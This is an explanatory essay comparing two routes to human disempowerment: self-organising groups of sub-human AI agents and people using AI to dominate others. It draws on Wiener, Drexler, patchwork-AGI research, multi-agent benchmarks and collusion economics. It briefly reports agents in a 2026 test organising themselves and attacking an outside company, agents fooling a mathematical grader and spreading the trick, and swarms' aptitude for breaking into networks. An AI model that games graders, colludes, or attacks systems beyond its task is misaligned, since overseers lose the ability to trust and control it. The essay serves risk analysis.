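# Self-organising groups of sub-human AI systems compared with people using AI to disempower other people

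## What are the two dangers, and why compare them?

People could lose control over their own lives through artificial intelligence (AI) in at least two ways. Many AI systems, none of which matches humans at every task, could come to act together, or merely interact, so that humans no longer control important decisions. Or the systems could do exactly what their owners want, and the owners could use them to take power from other people. The comparison matters for policy because a remedy for one danger may worsen the other. If a government puts all powerful AI under a single authority to keep groups of machines in check, it gives whoever runs that authority a tool for ruling everyone else. Spreading AI widely, so that no ruler can monopolise it, also increases the number of systems that might combine.

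### The governing machine

The argument over which of these dangers to fear is almost as old as the electronic computer. In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Father Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian, reviewed it in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any real computers existed at the time, and none in France. Dubarle nonetheless envisaged a "governing machine" that would collect data on production, markets and the average psychology of citizens, and use it to work out the likely course of events and the most favourable decision.

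Dubarle borrowed his reasoning from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. He treated politics as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the machine would be the best-informed player at every level and the only one able to coordinate all the others. It would not need violence, because every other player would have to choose between immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. But Dubarle saw that people react to the results of the game, which changes the rules and makes predictions fail. He cited the failure of the Gallup poll in the American election of 1948. He thought only two conditions could stabilise such a game. Either a skilled player exploits a mass of ignorant ones, or people have enough goodwill to refer their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. Either way, a small group ends up in charge. Dubarle soon became less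 enthusiastic about the idea. Triclot reports that by September 1950 he was assuring readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, took the idea of a governing machine seriously but did not expect the machine to rule. In his 1954 revision, he called it "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of the purposive, independent behaviour of a human being. He thought the real danger was that a person or a group of people might use such machines, which are helpless by themselves, to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". Political leaders might also do this without machines, by adopting political techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if someone had conceived them mechanically.

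He thought the machine needed a human master because it could not take into account the vast range of probability in human affairs. On its own, it could dominate only a society in which individuals no longer differed from one another. A ruler does not have to wait for such a society, because he already has purposes, officials and police. He can use a machine that only sorts people and roughly predicts their behaviour, since his staff can supply the judgement it lacks. On this argument, misuse can start while machines are still poor, though it gets worse as they improve.

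The distinction between a machine and the people who control it is less clear than this suggests. A few pages later, Wiener himself wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He counted bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations as machines in this sense. If he was right, the "people" who command an AI system may be an organisation that none of its members controls.

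Ten years later, Wiener's emphasis had shifted. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argues that machines can be dangerous without surpassing human intelligence, because they work much faster than people. Operators may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm occurs because the owner chose the wrong goal and could not interpret the results in time, not because anyone wanted power over others.

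One author, writing about machines far below human ability, described both a master who intends harm and one who intends no harm but loses control of the machines. His machines mostly worked alone, though.

### Agents, ecologies and the word "sub-human"

Today's concern is with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on a computer or through other people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which the system perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences, and starts again until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. A program that answers one question and then waits for the next does not run this loop.

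*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, includes only systems that reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a web browser) by themselves and accept a task in general terms, without step-by-step instructions. It also grades autonomy on a scale based on the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To be included, a system must do most of its work independently while still relying on a person for critical decisions. The scale measures how much a person still directs the system rather than how capable the system is, so a system of modest ability ranks high if its user only watches.

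An AI ecology is a population of different AI agents, services and automated firms that trade, communicate, compete and depend on one another. Self-organisation is order in a group, such as roles, norms or joint projects, that no outside designer or commander imposed. It can arise even among very simple members. Wiener described light-sensitive machines, made by the researcher Grey Walter, that each carried a light and so could stimulate the others. When several ran at once, they formed groups and reacted to one another in ways that Wiener thought most animal psychologists would call social behaviour if they saw it in living creatures. Those machines were harmless, and self-organisation becomes a danger only when the resulting order works against people and they cannot undo it.

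A "sub-human" system is an AI system that does not match a competent human across the full range of mental work, even if it beats humans at some tasks. In 1960, for example, Wiener noted that after 10 to 20 hours of play, learning programs for checkers could beat the people who had programmed them, yet were clumsy at finishing off a won game.

In late 2026 the unevenness is much greater. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. But when OpenAI measured how its research agents did on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in over half of the tasks that succeeded, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A system would rank above most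 experts on the first measure but below a dependable employee on the second.

"Sub-human" therefore describes a system's breadth and reliability, meaning whether it can do a whole job and keep doing it with nobody there to catch its errors. The term no longer means "weak", because a system can fall short on both and still outperform every human at the one skill that a break-in or a police state requires. Its gaps may also matter less in a group, since other systems may fill them. Both Eric Drexler's account of AI services and the idea of patchwork AGI (general intelligence that belongs to a network of specialised systems and to none of its members) depend on this possibility.

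### Power to and power over

Disempowerment means most people losing effective influence over the decisions that shape their lives. It does not automatically follow from machines becoming powerful. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates the claim that AI will gain power from the claim that humans will lose it, and finds that writers on the subject have focused mostly on the first.

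Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses an older distinction between "power to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and "power over", the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do. A researcher who cures cancer gains "power to" through wealth, and the patients gain it through health, without anyone having to lose. "Power over" can also be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs the training of a team that has agreed to it. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", and in those cases someone always loses.

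He uses these terms to show why a tempting argument fails as it stands. The argument is that AI systems will acquire power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The usual reason for accepting the first premise is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, but this is a reason to expect AI to acquire "power to". The second premise holds for domination, so the two premises use "power" in different senses. To repair the argument, one has to show either that AI systems would come to dominate people, or that they would build up or use their capacities in ways that hurt people, for example by taking resources that people need.

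Bales distinguishes three forms that the human loss could take:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a species loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Bales's definition counts the dictatorial whims of a single human as human influence. A world under one tyrant with obedient machines would therefore not be disenfranchised in his sense, though that would be little comfort to the tyrant's subjects. Anyone who measures the loss at the level of the species will tend to rank misuse by people as the lesser danger before looking at any evidence. A definition based on what most people lose avoids prejudging the comparison.

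Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions, but sets aside, the possibilities that a group of humans might use AI to disempower everyone else and that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and shape. He also leaves open what happens when many systems with modest aims interact. He observes that each might take only a little, but together they might strip people of necessary resources, as locusts strip vegetation. His distinction between "power to" and "power over" still helps with these cases. AI gives a dictator the power to do more, which he uses to gain power over his subjects. In an AI ecology, people might lose the power to earn a living or to change the rules without anyone gaining power over anyone else.

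One step in Bales's argument applies especially to systems of middling ability. He reasons that an AI system has a motive to control people only if it is strong enough to do so and still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. A weaker system could not control them, and a much stronger one would have little need to. Bales calls the range in between a Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. Neither misuse nor accidental harm from many interacting systems depends on this zone, because the motive for misuse comes from the human in command and accidental harm requires no motive to control people.

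A third view holds that the real danger is a single superhuman system. Its main assumptions are that the AI would be radically more capable than humans, have goals of very wide scope and pursue power without limit. Bales links these assumptions to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He judges their case relatively strong if the assumptions hold, but finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

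### Two questions for sorting cases

Two questions separate most of the cases people have in mind when they talk about AI and lost control: who sets the goal, and can anyone still stop the system? Wiener raised both in a 1960 article, where he urged people to make quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and warned that they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. The table applies both questions to four illustrative cases.

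| Case | Who sets the goal? | Does anyone remain able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dictator's surveillance system picks out likely dissidents for arrest. | The dictator. | The dictator can. The people under surveillance cannot. |
| Pricing algorithms at rival firms each learn that high prices pay, and prices stay high without any agreement. | Each firm tells its own algorithm to seek profit. Nobody chooses the joint result. | Each firm can switch off its own algorithm. A regulator could act against all of them, if it noticed. |
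| A swarm of AI agents abandons its task and takes up a project of its own. | People set the task. The project emerges within the group. | The operator can, if the operator finds out in time. |
| An economy runs on AI and no longer needs workers. | Nobody, for the economy as a whole. | No single person or body can. An owner who stops alone loses business to rivals. |

The surveillance system is human-directed misuse, meaning harm done by AI that does what the people in command of it want. The economy without workers is a loss of control with no culprit. The pricing algorithms are harder to classify. They look like misuse because the firms' owners asked for profit and got it at their customers' expense, but no owner ordered a cartel, and the harm exists only because the algorithms interact. The swarm is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents organised themselves during a test in July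 2026 and attacked an outside company.

To be "able to stop" a system, someone must have the authority and the technical means, know that there is something to stop, and be willing to accept the consequences. Wiener compared the lack of knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the brain gets no signals about their position. The operator of a swarm can similarly have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. The dictator has the switch and the knowledge but does not want to stop the system. In the economy without workers, each owner may see the problem clearly but still find that stopping alone would bankrupt them without solving it.

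The answers can also change over time. Wiener thought it was contradictory to want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and he remarked that clever Greek slaves must often have directed the Roman masters they were supposed to obey. A dictator who relies on AI to identify who is disloyal, and then to check the officials who might have contradicted it, could end up being directed by it in the same way. He would still give the orders, but he would be choosing among the enemies the system identified, and he might have no independent way to find out that it was wrong.

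## How could AI systems below human level add up to something more capable?

An aircraft company can build an airliner, although none of its employees could do so alone. Each employee knows part of the work, and the company has procedures for fitting the parts together. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler applied this idea to AI and described a general intelligence made up of many narrow services. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind described a version that might form without anyone designing it. If they are right, a group of sub-human systems could do work that people expect only from a system at or above human level, and an inspector who tested each system separately would miss this ability.

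### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI in terms of the services it provides, whereas most earlier writing about very advanced AI imagined one mind with goals of its own. A service is a task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating, recognising images or searching the internet. Drexler expected services to multiply until together they covered practically every task that people want done. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which each service could be a sub-human system.

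A fixed collection of services would leave gaps because people keep wanting new things. Drexler therefore proposes a service that develops new services. It would interpret a client's request, suggest how to meet it, ask about anything unclear, build and test a suitable system, and then monitor and upgrade it in use. Different AI systems could take on different steps, so no single system has to do everything. A collection that can produce a competent system for any new task has general ability, even if each member is narrow. For this reason, Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI system that can do any task that people routinely do. He also includes a service that coordinates the others and presents them through one interface, so a user might not be able to tell the collection from an AGI.

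Drexler had two reasons for expecting narrow parts. First, learning is faster in parallel, because one person can master organic chemistry without waiting for a colleague to master financial management. Second, work falls into clusters. A chemical plant needs both chemists and accountants, but they need to share only a little of what they know, and having one person do both jobs would gain little. Drexler found a similar pattern inside a translation system from 2017, in which a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The small networks all started with the same design but came to specialise in different features of the text during training.

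Someone or something must still send each job to the right system. Neural networks commonly represent a text, an image or a product as a long list of numbers, which acts as a position in a space of tens to thousands of dimensions, with similar things close together. Drexler proposed placing tasks and services in one such space. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two positions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near zero, so a value well above zero indicates that a task and a service belong together. Each service then covers a region of the space, and broader services cover larger regions. Uncovered regions correspond to services that nobody has developed. The service that develops new services covers a very large region but responds slowly, because it has to build something before it can help.

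Drexler thought this arrangement safer than a single AGI because developers can test the parts separately and set some of them to check others, and because a component optimised for a limited task has no spare resources for unrelated schemes. He also thought designers could easily prevent collusion. But he warned that connected services could "develop emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", because there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, or between deliberately pursuing a goal and reacting in ways shaped by blind selection. A collection of services could therefore act as if it were pursuing a goal that nobody had given it. Drexler expected developers to notice and avoid designs that produced such surprises, and he judged this easier than confining an AGI that rewrites itself. He did not specify the conditions under which such behaviour appears.

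The critics mostly doubted that separate services could compete. The economist Robin Hanson collected their objections in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, soon after Drexler's report came out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once had beaten systems that people assembled from designed parts. He expected comprehensive services to arrive first, but thought that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic argued that many complex tasks cannot be split into separate pieces, and that services needing similar abilities would work better merged. Peter McCluskey estimated that having people check every subtask in developing a cancer cure might delay it by hours to months compared with an agent working alone.

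Hanson leaned towards Drexler. Firms tend to do work themselves, rather than buy it from others, when it needs close coordination with their central decisions or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson argued that people had long overestimated how easily giant firms would form and how easily programmers could build large software without internal structure. He thought the dispute depends on how big the indivisible "lumps" of work are, which only experience can settle.

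Developments since 2019 support the critics on one point. A single large language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, whereas Drexler had pictured a separate system for each job. Companies still specialise these general models for particular jobs through instructions, tools and extra training. Many groups of agents today are copies of one model in different roles, so they are less diverse than Drexler's services.

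### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who cite Drexler as a forerunner, propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" spread across a network of agents that each fall short of AGI. Developers who deliberately build an AGI out of modules can add safeguards as they go. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that forms by itself, as agents with different owners start delegating work to one another, because people might not recognise it when it arrives.

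The hypothesis starts from the fact that AI agents have uneven skills, and that different agents have different weaknesses. These differences come partly from scaffolding, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls the order of its steps. Scaffolding written for one field makes an agent better in that field and often worse in others. Two agents built on the same model can therefore specialise in different things, and each can pass on the work that the other does better.

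Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the job among the other agents. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and market news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together, the four agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

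The example illustrates delegation well but is weak evidence for the larger claim. B, C and D mostly provide access to tools. If A's owner gave it a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, A might be able to write the report by itself. A patchwork general intelligence would need members that make up for one another's failures of judgement across far more than office work.

Cost gives businesses a reason to keep many agents. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so firms choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to keep a price advantage even if the best models become much cheaper. Progress would then depend heavily on routers, programs that decide which model handles each request. In this picture, AGI is a state of a whole economy of agents, and people mainly organise and check the work. The argument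 explains why there would be many systems, but it does not by itself show that their combined abilities would be general.

They also think groups of agents have advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model, which reduces conflicts of purpose. A coordinating agent can in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. They infer from this that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interaction, given enough computing power.

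For any of this to happen, agents must be able to find and understand one another. Two technical standards address this need. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. If connecting a new agent remains costly, few agents will be connected. If the cost falls close to zero, firms might connect agents faster than anyone can build safety measures for the network. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a slow start, since firms that adopted electricity and computers often saw measured productivity dip before it rose.

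The transition could also be sudden. A network might have all the necessary skills for some time but no good way to distribute work. If someone then released a better orchestrator, the same agents, unchanged, could immediately do much more. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might even form without a central orchestrator, if agents can look one another up in directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

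People can be part of a patchwork too. A network of AI agents might hire an expert to answer a narrow question, or a labourer to do physical work. Tomašev and colleagues still count this as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work. Wiener described organisations that use people as cogs, and in this case software would manage the people.

#### How would anyone know?

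A laboratory can test a single model before release, but a patchwork may have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise it by what the network achieves. It would routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, over a range of mental work broad enough to count as general intelligence. They suggest watching for several signs:

- The most capable coalitions of agents manage increasingly complex tasks.
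- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate.
- Stable clusters of agents with heavy traffic between them form inside the network. Tomašev and colleagues call these "intelligence cores".
- Problem-solving ability jumps suddenly while the agents also gather resources and coordinate more closely.

The clusters would be hard to track, because agents can copy themselves, create sub-agents, disappear and start again under another identity. The main criterion is also loose. A language model with a calculator can solve sums that neither could solve alone, since the calculator cannot read the question and the model may get the multiplication wrong. The difference between such a trivial pair and a general intelligence has to be breadth, but Tomašev and colleagues do not specify how much is enough. They accept that the change may be gradual, in which case monitors would have to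 follow trends rather than wait for a set threshold to be crossed.

The hypothesis remains a forecast. A Russian news report of December 2026, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, says the DeepMind team sees no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and accepts that AGI may arrive as a single model instead. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) share the expectation, writing in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may come through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

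### Why checking and repetition help

Groups can beat their members even when nobody is a specialist. Some simple arithmetic shows how, and also how the advantage disappears.

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes the job correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If a second agent catches and repairs four out of five errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step drops from 5% to 1%. The chance of finishing the job correctly then rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%, even though the first agent is no more accurate than before.

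The benefit depends on how many errors the checker catches and how many mistakes involving it adds. A checker that tends to miss the same errors as the worker might catch only one in five. Each exchange between the agents can also introduce mistakes, for example when a message leaves out something important. The table shows the results under these assumptions for the same job and for a job of 100 steps.

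| Arrangement | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone, 95% reliable at each step | 36% | 0.6% |
| Checker repairs four errors in five | 82% | 37% |
| Checker repairs one error in five | 44% | 1.7% |
| Checker repairs four in five, but exchanges ruin 2% of steps | 55% | 4.9% |

If exchanges between the worker and the checker ruined about 4% of the steps, they would cancel out the benefit of a good checker. With good checking and communication that adds no errors, the pair can do a job five times as long as the worker could alone, with about the same chance of success.

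Having many agents also helps when they all try the same problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Searching for a way into a computer network is this kind of problem, because there are many places to try and one opening may be enough.

The 87% is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Of the 100 attempts, about two are right and 98 are wrong. A test that accepts every right answer and wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong ones would let through about one wrong answer for every two right ones. At 10%, about five in six accepted answers would be wrong. An attacker trying to log in does not have this problem, since the login either works or fails. Someone looking for a good economic policy may wait years for the result and still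 not know what caused it.

Whether the attempts are independent matters just as much. A success rate of 2% could mean that every attempt at any problem has a 2% chance, or that the agents always solve one problem in 50 and never solve the others. In the second case, 100 attempts do no better than one. Real cases probably lie between the two. If the agents can solve only one problem in ten, and each attempt at it works 20% of the time, the average is again 2%, but 100 attempts solve only about 10% of the problems. Copies of one model are especially likely to fail on the same problems, because they tend to overlook the same things.

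### Tests of groups against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large controlled comparison of five ways of organising AI agents. It covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were groups. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralised groups had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised groups debated among themselves, and hybrid groups had an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. Each group shared roughly the same computing budget as the single agent, so it could outperform the single agent only by using that budget better.

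The results varied greatly with the task. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning and crafting in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

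In financial analysis, which Tomašev and colleagues used as their example, a single agent averaged 35% and a centralised group averaged 63%. The single agent followed one line of enquiry at a time and examined too little material, while the members of a group could examine different sources in parallel. Single agents did sometimes succeed, so the group was more reliable at a task they could already do. The result does not show that a group can do something none of its members could.

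The planning test used recipes from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The group used its budget on messages, and the average score fell from 57% with a single agent to 28% with a centralised group.

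Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks, because little remained to gain and coordination still added overhead. The models they tested date from 2025 and earlier, and single agents have since improved. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete, half the time, only software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on the same measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Such progress removes the reason for using a team on today's tasks, but not on harder tasks that a single agent still usually fails.

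Checking also mattered. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent groups but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator that checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the groups' error rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The statistical model behind the general findings explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back to test it. The software and command-line results are based on only 20 tasks for each combination.

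Cemri and colleagues had already sorted the ways groups of agents fail into 14 types. Kim and colleagues cite that work and explain why earlier studies made groups look better. On short tests, where an agent answers once and nothing in its surroundings changes, voting cancels out individual errors. When agents act over many steps, their understandings of the situation diverge, and they build on each other's mistakes.

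This is good evidence against the idea that ability grows with the number of agents alone, but it is less relevant to the danger, for two reasons. First, the fixed budget is realistic for a firm deciding how to spend its money, but new members of an AI ecology usually bring their own computing power. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats better coordination of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of the essay, gives Genewein's cautious estimate that the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030. A population of that size could waste most of its effort and still accomplish a great deal. Second, the independent groups joined their answers together without comparing them or voting, so they lacked the ability to recognise a success, on which the 87% in the earlier calculation depends.

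#### Mathematics and a wheat field

Mathematics offers the way to verify results that those groups lacked, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Commentators have credited swarms of a thousand agents with solving hundreds of open problems. However, the number of solved problems cannot show how much the swarm contributed, because a single agent with the same model and total computing time might have solved many of them too.

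Google makes similar claims for Teamwork, a system that gives each agent only the files and tools for its own narrow job and has separate "critic" agents recheck the result from scratch. РБК-Україна's *Google зібрала ШІ-агентів у команди*, a Ukrainian news report, describes two examples. Thirty agents with a physics simulator worked out the structure of complex molecules from magnetic resonance data, and their first answer was right 95% of the time. Another team translated a video decoder into a different programming language, producing about 170,000 lines of code. The new version initially ran four times slower than the original, but became 20 to 30% faster than it after the developers gave the agents tools for finding the slow parts. These are Google's own figures, and they don't include a comparison with a single agent. But the decoder result depended heavily on the agents being able to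 measure whether a change had helped.

Agents can exploit a faulty measurement in the same way. DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one found a way to fool the grader. The trick spread through the group in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026).

A less orderly experiment shows what can happen when a group has a vague goal and no test of success. In autumn 2026 researchers at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and Olam Labs placed 50 agents in Minecraft and told them to build a thriving civilisation in three hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, the agents apparently all ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and although dying had few consequences for them, the colony abandoned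 many of its ambitious projects. It survived, but became cautious and bureaucratic. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said they had seen similar behaviour when working with groups of coding agents.

The colony organised itself by creating an official post that nobody had asked for, but the post made its members less effective. The same researchers also set teams of GPT agents against teams of Anthropic's Claude agents in games with clear winners. When a fault stopped the players from breaking blocks, GPT agents diagnosed it and told one another how to get round it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In another game, the GPT teams won six matches out of seven. A group can spread one member's discovery quickly, but whether it does so depends on the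 model and the situation. The researchers list the effect of swarm size as an open question, so the colony's failure does not show that 50 agents did worse than five would have.

One theoretical model suggests that the capability of a group's members limits how specialised their roles can become. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) considers agents that share a code base, a task queue or limited computing power. Agents that do the same thing get in one another's way, so they gain by taking different roles. According to the model, crude agents can sustain only a little specialisation, "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". If that is right, patchwork AGI needs fairly capable members, and large numbers of weak agents could not replace them. The Minecraft colony fits the prediction loosely at best, because its agents ran on a recent and capable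 AI model.

#### Which tasks gain from numbers

Groups do best when a job divides into parts that can be done at the same time, when a single agent often fails, and when the group can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. Searching company records, proving theorems and testing molecular structures have most of these features. Extra agents hinder the work when each step depends on the one before, when all the agents must keep track of the same changing situation, or when one agent already does the job well.

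By this standard, breaking into a computer network suits a large group of agents, because there are many possible weaknesses to try and success is easy to recognise. Keeping control of a country or a company for years suits them less. Plans must stay consistent while opponents react to them, information about results arrives late, and the same situation cannot be repeated many times to test different choices. Groups of sub-human agents could therefore become dangerous at breaking into networks long before they could govern. Patchwork AGI in the full sense would need both abilities, and so far the good results come mainly from work that divides easily or that a computer can check.

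Better organisation could change this faster than better models would. Kim and colleagues tested only a few fixed arrangements and did not study specialisation among the agents, although both Drexler and Tomašev and colleagues rely on it. An orchestrator that matched the number of agents to each task would avoid much of the waste in the Minecraft tests, but it would also make the group's abilities harder to predict from tests of its members.

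## What would make separate AI systems act together, and does diversity prevent it?

A hundred AI systems with complementary skills pose no danger as a group if each acts independently. A company uses wages, contracts and managers to get its employees to work together, but a group of AI systems that formed by itself may have none of these. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members try to cooperate without an enforceable contract, and large cartels tend to collapse. Eric Drexler used related reasoning to argue that a varied collection of AI systems would be bad at conspiring. His argument is strong when one careful designer chooses and arranges the systems, but much weaker for the agents that companies deploy, because many of them are copies of one another.

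### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The members don't need to have a leader or want the same thing. People often describe countries and companies as having goals, and such descriptions can predict what happens next.

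Taken loosely, the test would let in almost anything, since a stone that is indifferent to everything acts rationally whatever it does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore look at how a group responds when something changes. They compare two causal models. The detailed model contains every member as a separate decision-maker, while the simple model contains one decision-maker for the whole group. An analyst makes a change in the detailed model, for example to one member's preferences, and translates it into the terms of the simple model. If M is the detailed model, M* the simple one and y the change, the requirement is

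P(τ(V); M, y) = P(V*; M*, ω(y))

Here V is what the members do, V* is what the group does, τ translates members' behaviour into group behaviour, and ω translates the change. Both models must give the same probabilities for the group's behaviour after every change under consideration. The group is an agent if the single decision-maker in the simple model always makes the best response for some goal. Excluding the stone also requires the decision-maker's policy to differ in at least some circumstances.

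The actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, shows why this matters for safety. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward an action will bring, and the actor picks the actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal, and a standard analysis of each part's incentives suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the world around it. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair, modelled as one agent, maximises the reward, so the pair does have this incentive, and checking the actor and the critic separately would miss it.

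They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen had a preferred level of pollution for their country, depending on the benefits at home and the harm from total world pollution. The researchers shifted citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new levels of pollution. They compared the model's average error with the error from assuming that nothing would change.

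| How citizens decide | Error, country as one agent | Error, assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Citizens disagreed under all three rules, but their country still behaved much like a single agent under the first two and not under the third. Disagreement therefore did not prevent collective agency, which depended on how the rule combined the citizens' choices. The simulation is only a proof of concept, and it assumes that every citizen responds perfectly to everyone else, which language models do not. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove the modest result that a group cannot be an agent in the full sense if every member follows a fixed policy that never adapts to the others or to its surroundings, as long as the simple model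 keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends.

A collective agent may be harmless, as a well-run charity is. Collusion is a narrower problem, in which systems cooperate against the interests of those they are meant to serve. One obstacle specific to collusion is that a member can often gain by betraying the rest.

### Why large cartels break

Suppose n sellers offer the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of M in each period, and each receives M/n. A seller who slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market and earn M, but only for one period. After that, the others compete with it and everyone's profit falls to zero.

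Whether betrayal pays depends on patience. Let δ be the value that a seller places today on a unit of profit in the next period, so that δ = 0.9 means a pound next period is worth 90 pence now. Staying in the cartel forever is worth

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = M / (n(1 − δ))

The cartel holds if this is at least M, the one-off gain from betrayal. Dividing both sides by M and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

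Two sellers need a δ of only 0.5 to collude. Ten need 0.9, and a hundred need 0.99, because each of the hundred passes up the chance to take the whole market, which is a hundred times its own share. On this reasoning, a large group of self-interested AI systems should find it hard to collude.

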